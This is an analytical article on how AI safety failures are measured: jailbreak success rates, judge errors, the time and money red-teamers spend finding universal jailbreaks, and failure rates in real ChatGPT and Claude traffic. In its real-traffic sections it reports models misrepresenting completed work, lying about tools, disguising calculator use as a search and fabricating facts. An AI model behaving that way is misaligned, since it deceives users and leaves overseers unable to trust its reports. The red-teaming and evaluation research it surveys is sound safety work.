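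The number of attempts can't fully explain why the two rankings differ, although a model with evenly spread weaknesses can look good after one attempt and bad after 15. At 2.94% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would achieve at most 36% of goals, but Luna's rate was 43.9%. Either the attackers in Anthropic's test improved as they went along, or Luna's one-attempt rate there was at least 3.8%. The two companies probably used attacks or goals of different difficulty, so neither ranking refutes the other.

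VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers, covering Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

### One message or a whole conversation

Some testers count a whole conversation, instead of a single message, as one attack. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models both ways. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single messages and 24.68% of the time with conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%.

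Amazon's Nova Lite had a jailbreak rate almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations than in single-message tests. If conversations had only given attackers extra chances, their rate would have been at least as high as the single-message rate. Cisco's two tests must therefore have differed in more than length, perhaps in the kinds of attack they used. A single-message rate can't substitute for a conversation rate, because it may be too high or too low.

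The rate also depends on the model's settings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the same research that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a conversation rate of 88.3% with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. A rate published under the model's name alone could be for either setting.

"Top-1" is another ambiguous label. Some papers use it to mean that at least one of several techniques achieved the goal, and a different one may work for each goal. Others use it for the success rate of the single best technique across all the goals, which is closer to measuring a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on many harmful requests). If one technique works only on the first five of ten goals and another works only on the last five, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. The best technique's score is also likely to be too high if the researchers picked or tuned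 the technique on the same goals they used for the test.

### Goals that aren't harmful

Even with the same number of attempts, the success rate depends on which goals the testers chose. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of use that large AI companies prohibit or restrict. These requests, sent once and unmodified, succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In a few categories, including adult content, some rates were between 80% and 94%.

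Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could help with something. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in the political category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had contrasted them with OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities.

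Harmless goals in a test inflate the failure rate and also give better scores to models that refuse ordinary questions. If half the requests are harmless, a model that answers those and refuses the rest has a 50% failure rate, while a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero.

Comparing categories within one test is risky for the same reason. A model may have a higher rate for adult content than for crime because the adult-content requests were milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests are samples of what people really ask, since the rates then describe how the model behaves in use.

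### Judges that make different mistakes

The other thing that has to match is the judging. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, t the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected one-shot rate is then

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, where half of each system's responses are harmful. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

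| Out of 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A comparison can therefore be unfair even if the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy. Testers need t and f separately for each system. They also need them for each attack technique, since some techniques produce rambling or invented answers that judges tend to mistake for real help.

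Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored the same jailbreak with two judges. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge built on ChatGPT, which reversed the ranking.

False alarms inflate the success rate more when each goal gets many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 100 adds at most one percentage point to the rate when each goal gets one attempt. Over 392 attempts, it would almost certainly record a success for any given goal. The study behind the 89% reduced this risk by sending only one response per goal to its final judge.

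### MLCommons' resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has tried to make jailbreak rates comparable by holding most of these things fixed. Goel and colleagues describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft release. Each model first answers 1,200 ordinary harmful requests in 12 categories. An automated attack generator then applies every tactic on a fixed list to every request, and the same judge scores all the responses. The headline figure is the

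resilience gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack.

Across 39 text models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% at baseline to 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 20 percentage points, and every model did worse. Subtracting the baseline partly corrects for badly chosen goals, because a harmless request that a model answers both times adds nothing to the gap.

A category can have a small gap and still do poorly under attack. Of the 12 categories, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, at 52.9%, down from only 59.3% without an attack. Hate had the largest gap, at 25.7 points, but its safe rate under attack was still above the category average. MLCommons therefore reports both safe rates as well as the gap.

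The benchmark counts per attack prompt and gives every tactic equal weight. Suppose there are 20 tactics, two of which each work on half the requests, and the rest never work. The attack success rate would be 5%, and adding ten more useless tactics would lower it to 3.3%. An attacker who knew the two good tactics would get at least half of the requests answered either way. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dilute the score, and they don't present it as an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They record the result of every tactic on every request, so MLCommons could also publish the share of requests on which at least one tactic worked.

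The judge's errors are a bigger worry. Goel and colleagues tested the judge on 921 items after applying all the attack tactics, and it passed 17.1% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe ones as harmful. With t = 0.829 and f = 0.297, the formula corrects the measured rate of harmful responses under attack from 39.9% to about 19%.

The judge must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary requests than on attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give harmful responses to 29.7% of ordinary requests, but the measured average was only 20.1%. So some of the 20-point gap comes from the judge. If the judge made no mistakes on ordinary requests, the true rates would be about 20% before the attacks and 19% under them, and the gap would vanish. That is an extreme assumption, and the 921 items may not have been typical of the benchmark.

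Goel and colleagues accept that the judge isn't accurate enough for a full release. They defend using it on the grounds that its signal is stable and that they grade each model relative to a reference model scored by the same judge. The comparison works if the judge makes similar mistakes on every model. Readers can't check whether it does, because the published error rates are a single pair covering all 39 models.

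## Counting the hours and money an attacker spends

Suppose attackers try 10,000 prompts on a model and only the last one works, but it is a universal jailbreak. The success rate is one in 10,000. If they then use the same technique 1,000 more times and it always works, the rate rises to 9%, even though the safeguards haven't changed. The failure rate of nuclear fuel elements depends on things like weld quality, so an engineer can expect next year's rate to resemble this year's. Jailbreaks have no such stable rate, because attackers decide what to try and how often to repeat it.

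Some researchers therefore measure the effort that one success takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computing needed to break it. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and then writes it. The attack success rate within ten attempts is 100% for both models, but the second took ten times the effort. Attackers have limited budgets and want a return on them, so Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers could protect a model by making attacks expensive, as well as by making them less likely to succeed.

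### From effort to risk

A developer can also compare the effort an attack takes with the effort attackers are willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could do this. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each tester has obtained against the hours spent. The developer then adds those hours to the time a novice would need to cause harm with an unprotected model, and estimates how many novices would persist for that long.

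Suppose that 100 people would be willing to spend 50 hours on an attack, but only 10 would spend 200. Safeguards that raise the time needed from 50 hours to 200 would then deter 90 of the 100. Calculating this from a success rate per attempt would also require guessing how many attempts each person would make. The method's weak point is its estimate of how long attackers would persist, which rests largely on expert judgement.

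### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. A universal jailbreak here meant one technique that got the model to comply with a high share of biological-misuse requests, whether or not its answers were accurate. The institute is a government body that works with the AI companies, and its testers pose as attackers. It has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

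In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) called time a "pretty rough metric". The team already knew of a public attack that worked on the first system, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. For the second system, the testers had to develop a new technique. An attacker who knows the public techniques would face the 40-fold increase, but the figure compares the time needed to use a known attack with the time needed to develop a new one.

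The time also depends on the kind of harm. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. That roughly thirtyfold difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

AISI's newer results are for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent, a security company, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within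 hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks. Comparing the six hours for GPT-5.5 with the previous year's seven is a poor way to judge progress, because the earlier figure was for biology, which developers have defended to a different degree.

### Hours and queries in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

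The headline figure for this test was more than 3,000 hours of attacks. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so even the number of hours was uncertain by a factor of more than two.

Those 4,720 hours were also spread over many people, and divided equally among everyone invited, they come to less than 12 hours each. Adding up hours makes sense for fuel bundles with a constant failure rate, but attackers learn as they go, so one person working for 1,000 hours may get much further than 100 people working for ten hours each.

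Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions. Only four of them went on to answer all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

The average of 50 hours leaves out the 335 people who failed. If they had spent ten hours each, the total for all participants would be 3,550 hours, or nearly 890 for each universal jailbreak found. The average describes how long the job takes a person who can do it, but someone who has to hire testers without knowing which of them will succeed would pay for something closer to the higher figure.

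Anthropic also used the 50 hours to assess its bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported flaws. The top payment of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour for a skilled tester. The company also monitors black markets, because a jailbreak that sells for more than the bounty would suggest the bounty is too low.

By 2026 Anthropic was reporting queries as well as hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

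| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 27 hours (average for four universal jailbreaks) |
| One large classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 33 hours (average for all five) |

These rates count techniques in the numerator, unlike the usual attack success rate, which counts harmful responses. A technique counts once even if its inventor uses it 1,000 times, which avoids the problem with the 10,000 prompts.

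The last two systems have the same rate per query but different rates per hour. Part of the difference arises because the hours were spent on different tasks, and a universal jailbreak should take longer to find than one that answers six questions. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between the two tests. Neither comparison is precise, because testers found only two vulnerabilities in one test and five in the other.

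Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on a final system, which also uses signals from inside the model, without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unsuccessful campaign gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find a jailbreak, and only for attackers like those who took part.

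### FAR.AI's average cost per jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of jailbreaking them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The researchers built 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and tested them on four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. In each domain, they first tried a candidate on eight requests. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a candidate as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

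Testers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The average cost, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in any one domain, and none of Grok's was universal in biology.

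Timm and colleagues raise two objections to their average per jailbreak. An attacker may need only one jailbreak rather than dozens, and minor variants of a single idea can inflate the count, which lowers the average.

The first objection matters less than it seems to. Suppose each candidate costs k dollars to test and a share r of them are universal. Testing N candidates costs Nk and finds Nr universal jailbreaks, so the average cost per jailbreak is k/r. An attacker who tests candidates at random and stops at the first success tests 1/r candidates on average, so the expected cost is also k/r. The two measures differ only if the attacker tests candidates differently from the researchers or if one measure corrects for duplicates. FAR.AI's alternative measure both assumes a different way of testing and corrects for duplicates.

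### The cost of finding one

The alternative assumes an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Each survivor gets another 95 attempts, or 103 in all, to confirm that it is reliable. If a share s of candidates survive the first test, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s. The attacker stops at the first candidate to pass both tests. If W of the N candidates would be expected to pass, that means going through about N/W of them. With an average price of c per attempt, the cost of finding one jailbreak is

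c × (8 + 95s) × (N/W) × R.

R corrects for duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates share no techniques, and rises as they share more.

Correcting for near-duplicates is hard to justify for an attacker who picks candidates at random, because they would find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. Duplicates matter more to an attacker whose own collection may lack the one idea that works. They also matter to the developer, who may be able to fix all ten near-identical jailbreaks at once.

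The table gives the cost of finding one jailbreak, with and without the quick first test.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

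Grok's safeguards were weakest in cyber by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak. But finding just one jailbreak cost more in cyber than in any of the other three domains where Grok failed. The $24 average is below the overall $58 because the overall figure includes spending in all five domains but counts a jailbreak that works in several of them only once.

The first test explains part of the reversal. In the chemical domain, it cut the cost to about a seventh, which implies that roughly 7% of candidates passed. In cyber, it cut the cost only to about a fifth, which implies that roughly 15% passed, or 150 of the 1,000. Grok had only 63 universal jailbreaks across all domains, so most of those 150 must not have been universal. The attacker would have paid for up to 95 more attempts on each non-universal candidate tested before finding the first universal one.

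Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it in this way would cost at least $14,200. They give the same lower bound for every combination of model and domain where they found no universal jailbreak, including all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' prices differ, so the bound seems to be a limit of the test rather than an estimate for any particular model.

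The biology results for Grok and Gemini may also be partly due to a strict automated judge. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that the judge had missed 20 of 60 successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every candidate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because ten candidates passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the judge missed only 11% of successes in cyber, so the effective threshold was probably higher in biology. This is less of a concern for Claude and GPT, because the checkers found no successful jailbreaks in 100 responses from an earlier model of each.

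### Skill, learning and published techniques

The effort an attack takes depends on who is attacking, which is the most obvious objection to measuring it. Timm and colleagues also had one experienced tester design 500 candidates. Of these, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random candidates. If each candidate had cost the same to test, the average cost per universal candidate on Grok would have fallen from $58 to about $5, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because more candidates would have reached the later stages. Neither figure includes the expert's pay.

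Skilled people can also succeed where a random search finds nothing. AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates was universal on that model. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which can work better against well-defended models. At Anthropic's rate of $520 an hour, six hours costs about $3,100, far less than the $14,200 minimum for random search on the newer models.

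Developers can allow for differences in skill by making the test easier than a real attack. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping a separate curve for each tester and recruiting testers who are, on average, more competent than the novices they represent. Both approaches make the estimate cautious, but neither measures how long a real attacker would take.

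Dollar figures are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating actual costs. When Timm and colleagues varied the first test, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper than Gemini at every setting, and the bound for Claude and GPT never fell below $12,500. The ranking is enough for some decisions. An attacker can choose among models, so the cheapest one that is capable enough matters more than the average, and $58 and $206 are both within almost anyone's budget.

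Effort figures also go out of date. Anthropic warned in 2025 that few testers had experience with classifiers, and that attackers would probably get better at beating them while developers improved their defences. A tester who starts with last year's discoveries needs fewer hours, even against unchanged safeguards. Evaluators can address this by repeating the tests with people who know the latest techniques and by dating every figure.

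Once a jailbreak is published, using it can take almost no effort. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which measures effort by the computing an attack uses, acknowledges that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero effort. Likewise, the 50 hours in Anthropic's challenge are the time the first person spends finding a jailbreak, and anyone who can copy it spends far less.

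For people who copy jailbreaks, a better measure is the share of days on which a working one is publicly available. Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks of its protected models to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. The share falls when jailbreaks are harder to find, and so appear less often, or when the developer fixes them faster. If a new one appears every 30 days and takes three days to fix, one is available on 10% of days.

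## Counting failures in real use, per message, conversation or user

Many AI failures involve no attacker. Someone asks an ordinary question and gets an invented fact, or a person in a crisis gets a careless reply. To measure how often such failures happen, a developer can sample real conversations and divide the number of failures by the number of messages, conversations or users.

### Why real traffic and tests give different rates

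An overall failure rate is a weighted average. If wᵢ is the share of use that is of kind i, and rᵢ is the failure rate for that kind, then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

A random sample of real traffic automatically weights each kind of request by how often it occurs. Test designers have to choose the weights themselves, and they usually favour hard cases because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank models.

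The weights matter because failure rates vary widely between kinds of use. Anthropic looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found some potential for this in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in almost none of those about software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares real ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts, but in real use only 13.7 of every 100,000 responses had that kind of failure, a rate about 1,200 times lower.

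The tests also sometimes got the direction of change wrong. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in real use. In 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly seven times, about as often as guessing would.

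Hard tests are still needed for rare, severe failures, because a random sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per weekly user and per message. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the per-user percentages represent large numbers of people.

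| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the last column would count some people twice, because the categories overlap.

These figures measure how often people show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. Safety engineers would call these cases demands, and the failure rate would be the share of demands that ChatGPT handled badly. OpenAI said that undesired responses had fallen by about 65% for the first two categories and 80% for the third, but didn't give the rates they fell from. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If those rates applied per person, 42,000 of the 1.2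 million people in the second row would still get a bad response each week at 3.5%, and 4,200 at 0.35%.

The user figures are higher than the message figures because one message is enough to count a person for the week, while all of that person's other messages go into the message denominator. The relationship is the same as between fuel assemblies and rods. If a share u of users show a sign, each of them sends k such messages on average, and the average user sends M messages a week, then

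share of messages = u × k/M.

For psychosis or mania, k/M is 0.01/0.07, or one-seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, people in this group would have sent an average of about five messages a week that showed signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is very approximate because the 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs.

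Signs this rare are also hard to detect. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, its false alarms alone would come to 0.01% of messages, which equals the published figure for psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

### The same failures in four units

Suppose 1,000 people each have two conversations a week for 50 weeks, with ten responses in each conversation. That makes a million responses, and 100 of them are failures. The table shows three ways those failures could be distributed.

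| Distribution of the 100 failures | Responses | Conversations | User-weeks | Users over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people have one failure each | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Two people have one failure every week | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ten people each have one conversation in which all ten responses fail | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1% |

The rate per response is the same in every row. The first two rows also have the same rates per conversation and per user-week. Only the yearly figure shows that one group of failures affected 50 times as many people as the other.

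OpenAI's weekly figures don't show whether the same users are counted each week. If 0.15% of users show suicidal signs each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. For a fixed group of 800 million users, that is between 1.2 million and 62 million people.

A long conversation can contain many failures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's analysis, describes conversations in which Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. A rate per conversation counts each of these conversations as one failure. The chance of failure can also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but that its safeguards could become less reliable after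 many messages.

A rate per response doesn't show how many people are affected, which someone planning support services needs to know. Anthropic argues for studying harm at the user level because its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

### Newer rates from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic studied about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 and reported its results per conversation. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. These conversations could lead to harm, but Anthropic couldn't confirm how many did.

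Williams and colleagues instead count failures per 100,000 responses. Some of their rates for GPT-5.4 in real use are:

| Failure | Per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 |

The emotional-reliance rate is almost the same as the 0.03% of messages that showed signs of attachment in OpenAI's 2025 figures, but the newer rate counts responses that broke OpenAI's rules.

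Comparing the two companies' rates would require knowing at least how long their conversations are. Anthropic's one in 1,300 is 77 per 100,000 conversations. If conversations averaged ten responses and each affected one had between one and ten bad responses, the rate would be 7.7 to 77 per 100,000 responses. The companies also look for different kinds of failure, so even an exact conversion wouldn't make their rates comparable.

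### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Failure rates in real traffic can be measured only after people have encountered the failures. Testing beforehand can miss rare failures because it covers far fewer messages. If a failure happens once in a million messages, a test of 1,000 messages has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a service that handles a billion messages can expect 1,000 cases.

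Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. Because a model's responses vary, a query that it refuses once may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Researchers can estimate that chance by sending the query many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest chances, so the method forecasts how high those chances will get as the number of queries grows.

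For a query with chance p of producing the behaviour, the researchers calculate a score,

−log(−log p),

which rises with p. They assume that the highest score among n queries follows a straight line,

highest score ≈ c + d × log n,

and estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is about 10^(−2.67), or one in 460. For 100,000 queries, it is about one in 60.

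As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of at least one failure among all the queries can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close when scaling from 900 queries to 90,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-1,000 risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

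Most of these experiments measured the chance of the model producing one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that checked whole responses for a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They also depended on deployment queries resembling those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when they fail.

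Williams and colleagues checked a different kind of forecast against real traffic, but did not test this method. They took conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. The failure rate among the replacements was their forecast for the new model. Across the GPT-5 releases they studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

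Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. They came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. They did better when the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of 11 cases, and a developer most needs a warning about these larger changes.

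OpenAI says the simulation can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues designed their method for such rare failures, so the simulation's accuracy is little evidence of how well their method would work in deployment.

### Objections to rates from real traffic

The most basic objection is that undetected failures count as successes. Williams and colleagues used an AI grader to judge the last response in each conversation. They acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model's intentions appearing in its written reasoning. OpenAI has said that signs of danger can be subtle and spread over many messages, so a count of single messages can miss some of them.

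Another objection is that only the developer has the data behind the denominator. Outsiders can't draw their own sample of ChatGPT conversations or check what OpenAI left out. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. Their rates may be accurate for the remaining traffic, but readers can infer little from them about an agent that edits a company's files.

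Public data can partly substitute for private data. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. OpenAI reports that using WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use.

Changes in use make it hard to compare model versions. Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations about relationships and 0.01% of all others. If relationships fall from 10% of conversations to 5%, the overall failure rate falls by 45%, even though the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Anthropic found that, among conversations users had rated, potentially harmful ones became more common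 between late 2024 and late 2025. It couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users or in which conversations they chose to rate.

A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a rate for each kind of use, or by running both models on the same conversations.

### Incident databases without a denominator

People outside the companies mostly rely on public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, which collect news reports of harm. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they contain only what somebody has made public or volunteered, while developers can keep fuller records to themselves. The number of recorded incidents is

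exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures reported.

If use triples, the failure rate halves and the share of failures reported doubles, the database will show three times as many incidents even though the technology has become twice as safe.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested the AI Incident Database on driverless cars, for which California requires companies to report both crashes and miles. The number of incidents in the database each month had almost no relationship to the number of crashes reported to the state (correlation 0.12). The database count stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024. Incidents per mile driven appeared to fall, but the decline could easily have been chance (p = 0.27).

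Few other uses of AI have an official denominator. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had starred popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. This measures interest in the tools, which may be a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the denominator before counting. An analyst would specify a group, an exposure and a period, then ask how many harmful events happen within them. As an example, the paper estimates how many American conversations about suicide or self-harm got a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

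| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. But the figures for harmful responses are probably much too high, because Mengesha and colleagues based them on OpenAI's results for deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests don't represent normal traffic. The researchers also applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every chatbot in both years, so the tripling of exposure comes entirely from growth in the number of users. The direction of the trend may be right, but even on their own assumptions they gave only a 59% chance that exposure had grown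 while harm per conversation had fallen.

Their search of the AI Incident Database shows how far reporting can distort a count. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of individual harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the new entries account for nearly all the increase, and one of them is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company that publishes such figures can look far worse than one that doesn't.

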